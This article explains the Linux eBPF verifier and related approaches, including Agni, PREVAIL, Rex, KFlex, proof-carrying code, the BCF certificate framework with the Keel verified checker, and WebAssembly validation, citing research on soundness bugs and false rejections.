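Agni, the tool that turns the verifier's code into formulas for a solver, covers all values at once. Shachnai, Vishwanathan and colleagues report in *Fixing Latent Unsound Abstract Operators in the eBPF Verifier* that it found 27 previously unknown bugs in 16 kernel versions from 4.14 to 5.19. Kernel developers had since fixed all of them in patches written for other purposes.

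Six operations, the 32-bit and 64-bit versions of AND, OR and XOR, were unsound only when considered alone. They sometimes copied an unsigned range into the signed one without checking that the minimum was still below the maximum. For example, if the unsigned range runs from 5 to 2⁶³, the signed range would have a minimum of 5 and a maximum of −2⁶³, because 2⁶³ becomes −2⁶³ when read as a signed number. A clean-up step at the end of every operation kept real programs from reaching such a state.

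This dependence made the proofs slow, because Agni had to analyse each operation together with the clean-up step. As developers made that step more complicated, the proofs for one kernel version went from taking about 2.5 hours to 36, and from Linux 6.4 onwards the solver did not finish even after weeks. Shachnai and colleagues repaired the six operations so that Agni could prove each operation and the clean-up step separately. The proofs for Linux 6.8 then took less than 30 minutes. A few kernel developers were already using Agni on new changes, and the researchers were working to add it to the kernel's continuous integration tests, which run automatically as the code changes.

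Agni would catch a repeat of the 2020 and 2021 errors in 32-bit bounds. Its theorem does not cover pruning, the list of pointer types that allow arithmetic, the arguments of kernel functions or the JIT compilers, and many of the other bugs occurred in those areas.

### When no number fits

*Detecting Empty Abstractions and Pruning Dead Paths in the Linux eBPF Verifier* describes a problem that lasted more than three years in the operations Agni had proved sound. Suppose a register certainly holds 15. Its tristate number is 1111, but its interval is still [0, 15]. The program tests whether the register is at most 10. An older version of the verifier checked only the interval, so it treated the true branch as possible and narrowed the interval to [0, 10] there. It then used the tristate number to raise the minimum to 15, which produced the impossible interval [15, 10]. When it detected this,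 it reset the register to "any number" and went on checking code that could never run.

Agni's theorem does not rule this out. It guarantees that every number in the range that satisfies the test stays in the range. Here no number satisfies the test, so the guarantee holds whatever the verifier does to the range.

Because of the mistake, the kernel rejected valid programs from the networking software Cilium after a machine restarted, and an entire cluster of machines lost its connections. The mistake did not in itself make the verifier accept unsafe programs. Developers had repaired one case after another since Linux 5.19.

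The researchers propose checking directly whether any number fits all of the verifier's descriptions. In one of their examples, the interval is [7, 9] and the tristate number is x10x, which allows 4, 5, 12 and 13. The first allowed number from 7 upward is 12, which is past 9, so no number fits. The branch can therefore never run, and the verifier can skip it. The complete check takes constant time, however large the ranges are. On 5,563 test configurations, it gave the same verdicts as the ordinary verifier and increased checking time by 1.48 percent on average. Zingerman's circular ranges can represent an empty range, but they miss cases like this one, where the interval falls between two numbers that the tristate number allows.

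The verifier can safely skip a branch on these grounds only if the operations that produced the ranges are sound, which the researchers' proof explicitly assumes. In 2017 the verifier skipped a branch because faulty arithmetic led it to conclude that the branch was dead. Developers can now use Agni to check that arithmetic whenever they change it.

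## Why do checkers reject safe programs?

Turing's theorem implies that any sound checker that always reaches a verdict must reject some safe programs, but most of the eBPF verifier's false rejections have other causes. The verifier may lose track of a fact that makes an access safe, reach its limit on how much analysis it does, or enforce a rule that bans a construct even where it is harmless.

### Facts that go missing

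Range tracking describes each register separately, so the verifier can miss a relationship between two of them. In November 2025 Hao Sun posted an example to the kernel mailing list, taken from a program that counts system calls. At the start r8 holds an unknown number, and r0 later points to a 501-byte map entry.

| Step | What is true | What the verifier records |
|---|---|---|
| Copy r8 to r1 and clear r1's upper half | r1 equals the lower half of r8 | r1 is any 32-bit number |
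| Exit if r1 is above 499 | The lower half of r8 is at most 499 | r1 is at most 499 |
| `r8 &= 511` | r8 is at most 499 | r8 is at most 511 |
| Write one byte at r0 + r8 | The write stays in the entry | Offset 511 would be outside |

After the copy, the verifier records that r1 and r8 are equal. The compiler clears the upper half of r1 with two shifts, and the first shift makes the verifier discard that record. The verifier then doesn't apply the result of the test on r1 to r8, so it rejects a safe write.

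In another of Sun's examples, a register holds a number from 0 to 255. The program sets a pointer to 0 unless the number is 6, and later uses the pointer only if the number is 6. The verifier cannot record "anything from 0 to 255 except 6", because an interval cannot leave out a value in the middle. So it follows an impossible path where the number is first not 6 and then 6, and rejects the program for using a null pointer. The circular ranges of 2026 would not help, since 0 to 5 and 7 to 255 are two separate arcs. Sun suggests splitting the analysis into separate paths after such a test, but notes that the verifier would then have more states to explore.

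### Too many paths

Suppose a program starts with r6 at 0 and tests 20 bits of a packet in turn. For each bit that is 1, the program adds a different power of two to r6, from 1 up to 524,288. It then uses r6 as an offset into a map entry of 1,048,576 bytes. The access is always safe because the 20 powers add up to 1,048,575.

The 20 tests create 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, paths. Each path ends with a different number in r6, so no saved state covers another and pruning never applies. Even though the verifier continues each path from where it branched, it processes the first test once, the second twice and the last 524,288 times. The total of 1,048,575 tests exceeds Linux's limit of one million instructions processed per program.

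If the tests changed nothing that mattered later, the states would match wherever two branches met, and the verifier could process each test about once. The programmer can also avoid the branches by shifting each bit into place in r6. The verifier then follows a single path and records r6 as a number with 20 unknown bits, which is all it needs to accept the access.

Ordinary code can cause the same problem. Gershuni, Amit and colleagues (2019), in *Simple and Precise Static Analysis of Untrusted Linux Kernel Extensions*, give the example of two string comparisons in a row. Each comparison can stop at any character, so the number of paths grows with the square of the maximum string length.

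### Loops and other banned constructs

The first eBPF verifier rejected every loop, even one that added up ten bytes and stopped. Programmers had the compiler unroll their loops, copying the body once for each pass. A program could have only 4,096 instructions, so a loop with a 50-instruction body could have at most 81 passes. Unrolling also failed if the number of passes depended on a value known only at run time, even when the program had checked that the value was below 100.

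The developers relaxed these rules in stages.

| Linux version | Year | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| 3.18 | 2014 | No loops, and at most 4,096 instructions |
| 5.2 | 2019 | Up to one million processed instructions for privileged users |
| 5.3 | 2019 | Loops pass if the verifier can follow them to the end |
| 5.17 | 2022 | The kernel function `bpf_loop` repeats part of a program |
| 6.4 | 2023 | Programs can write loops around kernel iterators |
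| 6.9 | 2024 | A hidden counter can end a loop at run time |

An instruction counts toward the limit of one million each time the verifier processes it. If a loop has 100 instructions and the states never match, it reaches the limit after 10,000 passes. `bpf_loop` and the iterators avoid most of this work, but programmers have to rewrite ordinary C loops to use them.

*SCEV-based Loop Analysis for the BPF Verifier* (Zingerman, 2026) describes a prototype that would let programmers keep their ordinary loops. If a counter i starts at 0 and the loop runs while i is below 1,000, the prototype gives i the range [0, 999] on entry and checks the body for all those values together. After two visits to the start of the loop, the states match and the verifier finishes checking the loop.

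This works badly when the loop also changes another register in a way the analysis cannot describe. Because i could have any value in its range, the loop might end on any pass, so the verifier explores 1,000 exits, each with a different value in the other register. Zingerman's current solution counts the remaining passes and allows only one exit, but the verifier must then again follow such loops one pass at a time.

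Zingerman tested the prototype on 6,705 programs. The old verifier had processed more than 10,000 instructions for 382 of them, and the prototype processed less than half as many for 89 of those. But the prototype rejected 38 programs that the old verifier had accepted, five of them because they reached the limit of one million processed instructions.

*Rex* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar restriction on locks. The verifier let a program hold only one lock at a time, because two programs can hang if each waits for a lock that the other holds. The rule also excluded programs that always take their locks in the same order, which can't hang this way.

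### Pleasing the verifier

Jia and colleagues searched the histories of three eBPF projects (Cilium, the Rust library Aya and the load balancer Katran) for changes that developers had made to get past the verifier. They found 72 such changes and confirmed that the original program had been safe in every case. They also discuss two problems from the research systems BMC and Electrode, which would explain why their categories add up to 74.

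| Workaround | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting or simplifying the program | 27 | BMC became seven programs instead of two |
| Steering the compiler | 22 | Cilium used assembly code for one load |
| Rearranging code to help the verifier | 15 | Cilium moved a policy check into its own function |
| Avoiding verifier bugs | 9 | Cilium changed a valid access that some kernels rejected |
| Rewriting standard functions | 1 | Aya wrote its own memory-copying loop |

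These counts come from a search for verifier problems, so they show how developers handle false rejections but not how often developers run into them.

BMC answers requests to Memcached, a program that keeps frequently used data in memory, before they leave the kernel. Its developers needed only two programs, one for incoming packets and one for outgoing packets, but the verifier's limits forced them to split the code into seven. These programs had to pass intermediate results to each other through maps. The developers also had to restrict how much data BMC could handle.

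Jia and colleagues blame these rejections on a "language-verifier gap". A C programmer follows the rules of C, which the compiler checks before it produces eBPF instructions. The verifier then checks those instructions against other rules, which guided neither the programmer nor the compiler.

The assembly code in Cilium shows how small a difference can make the verifier reject a safe program. The kernel's headers declare the field holding the packet's address as a 32-bit number, although it represents a pointer. LLVM loaded the field and copied it with a 32-bit instruction, so the verifier treated the copy as a plain number and rejected the next access through it. The C code was correct, so the developers wrote the load in assembly, which LLVM does not optimise.

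According to Jia and colleagues, many eBPF programs pass the verifier only if the developer compiles them at the optimisation level `-O2`. Sun found about 1,500 false rejections by recompiling the same source code with different compiler settings. The Linux Plumbers Conference's *eBPF Track* (2026) includes a talk by Vineet Gupta, who attributes the verifier's difficulties with code from GCC to the verifier having evolved alongside LLVM. The producer's compiler often determines whether a safe program will load, even though it isn't part of eBPF's trusted computing base.

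### Error messages in the wrong place

When the verifier rejects a program, it reports the instruction where it stopped. The mistake or unhelpful compiler choice that caused the rejection may be much earlier in the program.

For *Characterizing and Bridging the Diagnostic Gap in eBPF Verifier Rejections* (2026), Zheng, Ji and colleagues collected 936 reports from Stack Overflow, GitHub and the kernel's own tests. They could reproduce 235 rejections on Linux 6.15.11 with one version of the compiler Clang. The developer's fix changed the source code in 191 cases, which the researchers classify as program bugs. In the other 44, the source was correct, and the fix was in the compiler 18 times, the environment 14 times and the verifier 12 times.

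This does not mean that the false-rejection rate is 19 percent. Some of the 191 "bugs" may have been harmless, because developers often change the source of a safe program to satisfy the verifier, as the 72 changes in the Rex study show. The sample also includes kernel tests, many of which exist to confirm that the verifier rejects a bad program.

The findings about error messages don't depend on that classification. Of the 235 rejections, 47 percent returned only the general error code EINVAL ("invalid argument"). The most common message, for a memory access through a plain number, appeared in 28 rejections with nine different causes.

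One of these programs sets a pointer to the position after a packet's IPv4 or IPv6 header, compares it with the packet's end, and then reads a port number from that position. The compiler merged the IPv4 and IPv6 cases in a way that hid the pointer's type on one path, so the verifier rejected the read even though the program had just checked the pointer. In the verifier's log, register r5 is a packet pointer in an earlier state and the plain number 40 in a later one.

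Zheng and colleagues wrote bpfix, a tool that searches the log for such changes and reports where the program lost the property it needed. They gave 75 broken programs to three language models, once with the raw log and once with bpfix's explanation. The number of successful first attempts rose from 22 to 38 for Qwen3.6 27B, from 28 to 38 for GLM 5.2 and from 0 to 8 for the much smaller Qwen2.5 3B. None of the three was among the strongest models of 2026, so the gain matters more than the totals.

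Given the raw log, Qwen3.6 failed to repair 53 programs. In 22 of those cases, the verifier accepted the attempted repair and it passed a functional test, but it failed a further test of whether it kept the meaning of the source.

### Tracking relations with PREVAIL

Gershuni and colleagues built a different verifier, PREVAIL, which Microsoft's eBPF for Windows uses, according to *prevail understanding the windows ebpf verifier* (2023). It uses the Zone domain, which records upper bounds on the differences between pairs of values, in the form X − Y ≤ C, where C is a constant.

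PREVAIL also combines the states from different paths where they meet, so the number of paths does not matter. Suppose r1 and r2 are both 2 on one path and both 6 on another. A verifier that combined only the intervals would record [2, 6] for each register and have to allow for r1 being 2 while r2 is 6. The Zone domain also keeps r1 − r2 ≤ 0 and r2 − r1 ≤ 0, which together imply that the registers are equal.

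The researchers chose this form by experiment. On 111 real programs, intervals alone were not precise enough, and two richer kinds of description took too long without accepting more programs. They then tried PREVAIL on 81 further programs, and it wrongly rejected one. It took at most 5.2 seconds per program, though the Linux verifier was faster. Developers had adapted most of these programs to the Linux verifier, so the test is weaker evidence about unadapted code.

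The Zone domain alone would not get Sun's system-call counter accepted, because "r1 equals the lower half of r8" is not a limit on the difference between two values. Although the 2019 version accepted programs with loops, it did not check that the loops ended.

### Moving checks into a compiler or to run time

Jia and colleagues went further and removed the verifier. In their system, Rex, programmers write kernel extensions in the safe part of Rust, a language whose compiler prevents most memory errors. The compiled program checks array bounds as it runs, and a watchdog timer stops it if it runs too long. Programmers can then write loops and large programs without a verifier having to prove that they end. Their version of BMC has 326 lines of Rust, compared with 513 lines of C in the original.

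The kernel now has to trust the Rust compiler, which Jia and colleagues acknowledge is larger than the eBPF verifier. It also has to trust a library of about 3,500 lines, 360 of them in unsafe Rust, and about 2,200 lines of C for loading and running extensions. Rex is meant to stop accidents, not attacks, and only administrators can load extensions. Like the verified compiler of Kroll and colleagues, Rex does not let a host admit machine code from an untrusted source.

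*Slaying the BPF Verifier* (Gattani, 2026) reports that Rex's run-time protection had considerable drawbacks, and presents a new version in which the compiler rules out panics, the errors that make a Rust program stop. This could bring back some false rejections. Jia and colleagues had warned that fully automatic tools for proving that a program cannot panic were likely to reopen the gap between language and verifier.

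In *Fast, Flexible, and Practical Kernel Extensions*, Dwivedi, Iyer and Kashyap describe KFlex, which keeps the eBPF verifier but gives it less to prove. The verifier still checks how an extension uses kernel objects. For the extension's own memory and for termination, KFlex relies on run-time checks, which it omits where the verifier can show that they are unnecessary. It inserts points in each loop where the kernel can cancel the extension, so a loop can pass even if nobody can prove that it ends. RS3Lab, the group behind KFlex, says that several KFlex mechanisms are now part of Linux. Jia and colleagues object that programmers must still satisfy most of the old verifier's checks.

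### Languages whose programs always pass

Programmers can avoid dealing with the verifier by writing in a small special-purpose language. *Kernel Extension DSLs Should Be Verifier-Safe!* (Solleza, Adam and colleagues, 2025) argues that every valid program in such a language should produce eBPF code that the verifier accepts.

To avoid rejections, Solleza and colleagues give each basic operation a minimal eBPF function, which the language's developers test against the verifier in advance. For a query about slow system calls, one function records when a call starts and another records when it ends. An ordinary program does the rest outside the kernel, where the verifier's rules don't apply. A compiler could also generate several versions of a program and try to load each one, but this is slow. It could use a model of the verifier to predict which versions will pass, but the model can be wrong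 because the verifier has no complete specification.

This guarantees that every query will run, but sending every event out of the kernel is slow. In a test with the database RocksDB, it reduced throughput by about 73 percent, compared with 1 to 5 percent for expert-optimised eBPF code. Moving more of the query into the kernel reduced the loss to about the same level as the expert's code. However, the researchers put those programs together themselves, and no one has yet built a compiler that reliably finds such a division.

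| Remedy | Effect on the trusted computing base | What it still rejects |
|---|---|---|
| PREVAIL | Replaces the verifier with another analyser and its library | Programs that need facts it cannot express |
| Rex | Replaces the verifier with the Rust compiler, a library and a runtime | Programs outside its safe subset of Rust |
| KFlex | Adds run-time checks and cancellation to the verifier | Uses of kernel objects that the verifier cannot follow |
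| Verifier-safe languages | Adds nothing, because the verifier checks the output | Programs that the language cannot express |

### What SFI and WebAssembly leave unproved

An SFI checker would accept all of this section's example programs after recompilation. Recompiling the system-call counter would add a guard before its write, so the checker would accept the write whether the offset was 499 or 511. It would read each of the 20 tests once, because its rules do not depend on the execution path. Its policy does not cover loops or locks. WebAssembly would accept the programs too, because it also checks memory bounds at run time. Nearly any C program can run under either system if its compiler supports the format and the runtime provides the services it needs.

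Both systems can be this permissive because they guarantee only confinement. Confinement alone would not be enough for eBPF programs, which work directly on kernel objects.

Designers have to balance soundness, precision and simplicity. LFI's checker is simple enough to prove sound, but a tool must first rewrite the program to add guards. The Linux verifier accepts many programs without such guards, but it requires thousands of lines of analysis code and has had repeated soundness bugs. PREVAIL rests on a general theory of sound analysis and tracks more relations, but takes longer. Rex simplifies the kernel's task by trusting a large compiler, while KFlex adds some run-time checks to reduce what the verifier must prove.

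Sun has proposed a series of kernel patches for cases where the Linux verifier loses track of a relation. A program outside the kernel would prove the missing fact, and the kernel would only check the proof.

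## Can the author of the code supply a proof?

In 1996, George Necula and Peter Lee proposed the same division of work in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* and called it proof-carrying code. The producer delivers a program with a proof that it is safe, and the host only checks the proof. Finding a proof may take a long search, but checking one is easy because the checker only has to confirm that each step follows from earlier steps by a known rule.

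### Policy, condition, proof and checker

The host first publishes a safety policy that specifies what the code may assume when it starts, which accesses it may make, and which rules a proof may use. A policy for a packet filter might guarantee that every packet has at least 64 bytes and allow the filter to read only inside the packet.

When a program arrives, the host scans its code and generates a verification condition, a formula whose truth implies that the program obeys the policy. If a filter reads eight bytes starting at offset 16, for example, the condition is that bytes 16 to 23 lie inside any packet of at least 64 bytes, which is simple to prove. For a loop, the producer must supply an invariant that is true at the start of every pass, and the condition then includes the claim that each pass preserves it.

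The host derives a safety condition from the code it is about to run, and a small checker confirms that the producer's proof establishes that condition. A producer therefore can't pair a dangerous program with a proof about a harmless one. If someone changes the program before it reaches the host, the proof either fails or still shows that the changed program is safe.

Necula and Lee tried this on packet filters they had written by hand in Alpha assembly language. Checking a proof took between 1 and 3 milliseconds, once per filter. The filters then ran without run-time checks and were faster than filters that used the original BPF, software fault isolation or the safe language Modula-3. But the filters were short, and Necula and Lee named producing the proofs as the main practical difficulty.

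In their design, the host still has to trust the rules in the policy. If one of them is wrong, a producer can use it to give a valid proof of a false statement. Andrew Appel addressed this in *Foundational Proof-Carrying Code* (2001). He started from definitions of safety and of what each machine instruction does, written in ordinary mathematical logic. Every further rule must then be proved as a theorem. The host trusts the definitions, the logic and a checker for that logic, but no special safety rules.

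### ExoBPF and VEP

In 2021, Luke Nelson, who had worked on the verified eBPF compilers of 2020, presented ExoBPF, a proof-carrying design for eBPF, with Xi Wang and Emina Torlak. Fink (2026) explains in *Proof-Carrying Verification for eBPF* that its proofs relied on a definition of eBPF in Lean, a proof assistant similar to Coq. According to *Keel*, the proofs turned out to be very large, and the project was disbanded.

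*VEP* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which programmers annotate their C code. For a loop that fills an array of n characters, for example, they would state that the counter i stays between 0 and n. A tool outside the kernel uses a solver to prove that the annotated program is safe. A compiler then translates the code, annotations and proofs together into eBPF, and a checker in the kernel checks the result without a solver. The host must trust this checker but not the proof tool or the compiler.

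| Safe programs accepted | Linux 5.15 | PREVAIL | VEP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linux samples | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| PREVAIL samples | 6 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| C string functions | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

All three systems rejected all ten unsafe programs in the test, but VEP's perfect score required the programmer to annotate the code. The string functions needed 112 lines of annotations for 321 lines of code. A 63-line function that chooses a server by its text key became 350 lines of annotated bytecode with 5,800 lines of proof. These are small programs, and anyone with a large existing program would have to annotate it and switch to VEP's compiler, which so far performs few optimisations.

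### Asking for a proof only when the verifier is stuck

Hao Sun and Zhendong Su's eBPF Certificate Framework (BCF) needs no annotations and works with ordinary compilers. Sun outlined the idea in 2024. The existing verifier checks as much as it can and relies on a proof only where the value ranges it computes are too coarse.

When the verifier is about to reject an access, BCF does the following, as Sun explains:

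1. The verifier goes back along the current path to the instructions that produced the register in question.
2. It goes forward again and records exact formulas in place of ranges.
3. It combines them into a condition of the form P ∧ ¬C. P means that the program took this path, and C means that the access is safe, so the whole condition describes an unsafe access.
4. The kernel saves its progress and hands the condition to the program that is loading the eBPF code.
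5. That program runs the solver cvc5. If no values satisfy the condition, cvc5 produces a proof of this, called a refutation.
6. The kernel checks the refutation and continues from where it stopped, now with a tighter range or with the impossible path removed.

If some values satisfy the condition, no valid refutation exists and the verifier should reject the program as before. Solvers of this kind have more than 500,000 lines of code, while BCF's proof checker has about 5,000.

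Yalu Cai and Santosh Nagarakatte's Proof-Carrying BPF (2026) uses the same kind of refutation but prepares it at compile time. The compiler runs a copy of the kernel's verifier, records where the verifier gets stuck, and stores the proofs in the program's file, so the kernel doesn't have to wait for a solver.

### Two stack traces in 800 bytes

*Keel* illustrates what a refutation contains with a program that records two stack traces (lists of the functions that were running) one after the other in an 800-byte buffer. The first call may write up to 800 bytes and returns the number it wrote, `usize`. The second call starts at position `usize` and may write up to 800 − `usize` bytes. If the first trace takes 300 bytes, the second starts at byte 300, has room for 500, and ends at byte 800 at the latest.

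The verifier determines that `usize` and 800 − `usize` are each between 0 and 800. It tracks the two ranges separately, so it adds their maximums, calculates that the second write could reach byte 1,600, and rejects the program.

BCF's condition is satisfiable if some value of `usize` between 0 and 800 makes the start of the second write plus its maximum length more than 800. The refutation from cvc5, which shows that no such value exists, has 33 steps and takes up 852 bytes.

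| Step | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| 1 | `usize` + (800 − `usize`) = 800 |
| 22 | The second write starts at `usize` |
| 24 | The furthest the second write can reach is 800 |
| 29 | "The furthest point is above 800" is false |
| 31 | The condition requires the furthest point to be above 800 |
| 32 | Contradiction |

Steps 3 to 22 only show that `usize` is unchanged by conversion from 32 bits to 64 and back. Details like this make proofs long. In Sun's own example, the verifier follows an impossible path on which a register that can hold only 0 or −134 must equal −136. A person sees the contradiction at once, but cvc5's proof has 715 steps and takes up 17,244 bytes.

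A checker could be much smaller if it accepted only very basic steps. Sun says that two rules would be enough in theory, and that most of BCF's 50 rules exist to keep proofs short. The proofs in his tests ranged from 168 bytes to 8.4 MB, and the kernel checked the largest in about three seconds. With BCF, the verifier accepted 403 of 512 programs that it had rejected before.

### The maintainers' questions

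Starovoitov replied to the patches in November 2025 and warned that his message was "not a review yet". He asked why Sun reported 512 programs when his collection had about 1,500, many of which failed in similar ways. Sun answered that the full collection had 1,588 files, some of them the same source compiled with different settings. He had kept the 512 that led the verifier through different analyses.

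Starovoitov also asked which weaknesses of the verifier remained beyond the three in Sun and Su's paper. One of the three was the buffer problem above, and the others involved a shift by 31 bits and a mask of 0xFFFF. If a few weaknesses caused most of the rejections, developers could repair each one in the verifier and would not have to add BCF's proof checker to Linux.

They have since done this for the shift by letting the verifier split its analysis into two paths. But that feature contained the error with OR known as CVE-2026-31413. Repairing weaknesses one at a time can therefore introduce new errors, which makes Sun's case for proofs stronger than the three examples alone suggest.

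Linux does not appear to have merged BCF. Sun posted the first 17 patches as a request for comments, with only the frame of the checker in them, and left the proof rules for later sets. In November 2026, *Keel* tested BCF by applying the BCF patches to Linux 6.19-rc1.

### Thirteen bugs in the proof checker

Sun argued that the proof checker would be easier to maintain than the verifier. A new verifier feature can affect every instruction as well as path pruning, whereas the proof rules are independent, so adding one cannot break the others.

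*Keel* reports that Cai, Nagarakatte and their colleague Tung-Che Chang found 13 previously unknown bugs in BCF's checker when they wrote a formal version of it.

| Kind of error | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No check at all | 1 | Accepts any equation presented as a simplification |
| Unsound rule | 6 | Treats joining two bit strings as if their order did not matter |
| Missing check | 4 | Applies "not" to a number |
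| Memory error | 2 | Allows 128 entries in an array with room for 64 |

The first bug affects the buffer example. BCF's checker accepted step 1, the sum that the verifier couldn't work out, without checking it. It printed a warning and added the equation to its list of proved facts. In BCF's own evaluation, the checker accepted 7.2 percent of all proof steps this way.

Those steps seem to have been true, since exactly the same programs load with a checker that does examine them. Sun had tested BCF on proofs from cvc5, and the tools he used to detect memory errors found none. Such tests mainly show that a checker accepts valid proofs. An attacker can send any proof, so the safety of the kernel depends on how the checker handles invalid ones.

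One of the unsound rules simplifies the comparison y × a < x × a by removing the multiplication. It instead requires that y and x differ, that a is not zero, and that "y is less than x" and "a is positive" are either both true or both false. This is correct for ordinary integers, because multiplying by a positive number preserves the order and multiplying by a negative number reverses it.

Registers have a fixed size, however. Signed 8-bit numbers run from −128 to 127, so if y = 64, x = 0 and a = 2, then y × a wraps around to −128.

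| | Ordinary integers | 8-bit numbers |
|---|---|---|
| 64 × 2 | 128 | −128 |
| 0 × 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Is the first product smaller? | No | Yes |
| Answer under the rule | No | No |

The product of two 8-bit numbers can need 16 bits, but BCF's checker did not require that many. With 8-bit numbers, the rule therefore treats a true statement and a false one as equivalent.

A single false fact is enough to derive a contradiction, which BCF counts as a refutation. The researchers used this error to build a 13-step certificate that BCF's checker accepts for every condition, including one that is always true. BCF also accepted forged certificates when they tried them in a running kernel. With such a certificate, the kernel would allow an access that it had correctly identified as dangerous. Sun's patches enable BCF only for privileged users, which limits who could use a forged certificate.

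The bugs also weaken Sun's argument about independent rules. Even if the rules are logically independent, the C code for them shares memory. One rule sorted the parts of a formula in place, and in a special case it rearranged a formula that earlier conclusions also used. A step could thus change the meaning of facts already proved, and even of the condition being refuted. Two of the missing checks seemed harmless separately but could together produce a contradiction from a condition that had solutions.

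### What Keel proves

*Keel* presents a replacement for BCF's checker that reads the same certificates. The researchers first wrote the checker as a mathematical program in Lean and proved that if it accepts a certificate, no values satisfy the condition. The proof is again by induction. If some values did satisfy the condition, everything on the list of proved facts would be true, because each rule adds only facts that follow from the condition and earlier steps. But an accepted certificate ends with "false", so no values can satisfy the condition.

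This makes Keel foundational in Appel's sense, because its proof rules are theorems that the kernel doesn't have to take on trust. Simplification rules such as the faulty one are entries in a table of 164, each with its own proof. The researchers discovered the wrapping error when the proof for BCF's version of the entry failed. Keel's version also requires the product to have enough bits. To test how hard it is to extend the table, the researchers added 13 rules, which took a median of 35 lines of Lean each and required no change to the checker's C functions.

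A kernel can't run Lean, so the researchers also wrote the checker in a small subset of C that they defined in Lean. They proved that the C version accepts a certificate only if the mathematical version does. The C version also never reads or writes outside its own memory, and it frees everything it allocates, even when an allocation fails.

The last guarantee limits the time and memory Keel uses, since a short malicious certificate could otherwise keep the kernel busy for hours. Keel starts with one budget for time and one for memory, both proportional to the size of the input. It subtracts from them before any work whose amount depends on the input, and rejects the certificate when a budget runs out. This makes the proof much simpler, because even a badly filled hash table cannot make Keel exceed its budget. No certificate in the tests used more than about a third of its budget. The limit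 in the theorem is very loose, allowing roughly two million times as much work per byte as any of them needed.

| | BCF's checker | Keel |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of C | 5,535 | 6,616 |
| Files loaded, of 1,588 | 1,226 | 1,226 |
| Separate certificates accepted, of 1,891 | 1,522 | 1,538 |
| Peak memory for the median certificate | 10 KB | 13 KB |

Keel was also 1.3 times as fast as BCF in total, and twice as fast on the slowest 1.4 percent of certificates. It stores each formula only once, so it checks whether two formulas are equal by comparing two numbers, while BCF compares them piece by piece. The gain barely shortens a program's load time, because the solver and the verifier account for nearly all of it.

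The two proofs together have about ten lines for every line of C in the checker. The one that connects the C code to the mathematical version has 52,398 lines, and the one about resource use has 12,863. Lean checks both in full, including the parts that the researchers developed with AI tools. The researchers also ran Keel on about 64 million altered certificates, and it never crashed, hung or leaked memory.

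### Proving the right condition

Keel's guarantee assumes that the verifier gives it the right condition. If the condition is wrong, even a valid refutation proves nothing about the program. Sun's first set of patches changes about 1,400 lines of `verifier.c`, much of it to trace instructions and build these conditions, and Keel's proofs do not cover that code. The host also has to trust the rest of the verifier, because BCF is used only where the verifier would otherwise reject the program. If the verifier wrongly considers an access safe, no certificate is required.

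Some smaller parts also remain trusted: the definition of arithmetic on bits, the definition of the C subset, the assumed behaviour of seven kernel functions, the 268-line program that prints the C code, and the C compiler. The researchers reduced the risk of an error in the C subset's definition by proving that it agrees with the definition of C used by the verified compiler CompCert.

Fink proposes eliminating the existing verifier's search, which would bring eBPF close to the 1996 design. The producer's tool would supply the invariants for every loop and block of code. For a loop over a packet, the kernel would check that the invariant is true at the start, that each pass preserves it, and that it guarantees every access is safe. An early prototype handles some eBPF programs and seems to do best on large ones, where the present verifier has to explore many paths.

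Such a checker needs a complete written safety policy, which the current verifier has never had. The policy would have to cover every instruction, every kernel function a program may call and every kind of object it may borrow, and developers would have to update it whenever the kernel changed. Fink describes this as a central design problem and asks the eBPF developers whether they could maintain such a policy.

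## What has to be trusted when WebAssembly runs?

Unlike eBPF, WebAssembly has a complete set of written rules. Its standard defines in mathematical notation what each instruction does and which modules are valid. The validator checks that a module is valid before it runs. Usually nothing checks the machine code that the host's compiler then produces, so the host has to trust the compiler and the runtime as well as the validator.

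### One pass over the code

Native Client needed bundles and masks because an x86 program can jump to any byte. WebAssembly has no instruction that jumps to a computed address. Its code consists of nested blocks, and a branch can only leave a block that contains it or, if the block is a loop, return to its start. A call either specifies a function by its number or looks it up in a table, in which case the engine checks the function's type during the call. The engine keeps return addresses where no WebAssembly instruction can change them.

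Instructions take their operands from a stack and put their results back on it. The validator tracks only the types of these values, such as i32 for a 32-bit integer, and every block declares which types it leaves on the stack.

The function below receives an address. It returns 0 if the address is 0, and otherwise returns the 32-bit number stored there.

| Instruction | Effect when it runs | Types in the block afterwards |
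|---|---|---|
| `block (result i32)` | Starts a block that must leave one i32 | None |
| `i32.const 0` | Adds the number 0 | i32 |
| `local.get 0` | Adds the address | i32, i32 |
| `i32.eqz` | Replaces the address with 1 if it is 0, otherwise with 0 | i32, i32 |
| `br_if 0` | Removes the test result and leaves the block if it was 1 | i32 |
| `drop` | Removes the number 0 | None |
| `local.get 0` | Adds the address | i32 |
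| `i32.load` | Replaces the address with the number stored there | i32 |
| `end` | Ends the block | i32 |

Execution can leave this block by branching at `br_if` or by reaching `end`. The validator confirms that the branch would carry an i32 out of the block, and that exactly one i32 remains at `end` if the program did not branch. Both match the block's declaration, so the validator can check the code after the block once, whichever way execution arrives. WebAssembly's validator reads each instruction only once, while the eBPF verifier might have to follow a million paths through 20 consecutive branches.

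If the producer left out `drop`, two values would remain at `end` and the validator would reject the function, even though the extra value is harmless. A compiler can easily add the missing instruction.

The validator accepts `i32.load` if the module has a memory and the operand is an i32. It does not check whether the address is in bounds. The standard requires the engine to stop the program at run time if the address is out of bounds.

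### What the soundness proof covers

In 2018 Conrad Watt of the University of Cambridge formalized the definition of WebAssembly in Isabelle, a proof assistant like Coq, and proved that WebAssembly's type system is sound. The proof shows that a valid program remains valid after each step, and that a valid program has finished, has stopped with a trap, or can take another step. By induction, a valid program never reaches a state for which the language has no rule, such as an addition with nothing on the stack. The work exposed several errors in the official specification.

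Confinement is almost automatic in WebAssembly's definition, which treats a module's memory as an array of bytes and gives the module no way to refer to a byte outside it. In a real browser, the array is part of the host's address space, and the compiler, which Watt's theorem does not cover, has to keep every access within the array. Watt also wrote a verified type checker, but browsers use their own validators. The theorem therefore shows that the rules are right, but not that a given browser applies them correctly.

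The rules have also grown since Watt's 2018 proof. WebAssembly 3.0, completed in September 2025, adds 64-bit memories, exceptions, and structures and arrays that the engine frees automatically. Modules can now define types that refer to each other, and the validator has to check whether a value of one type can be used in place of another.

### How a compiler keeps a module in its memory

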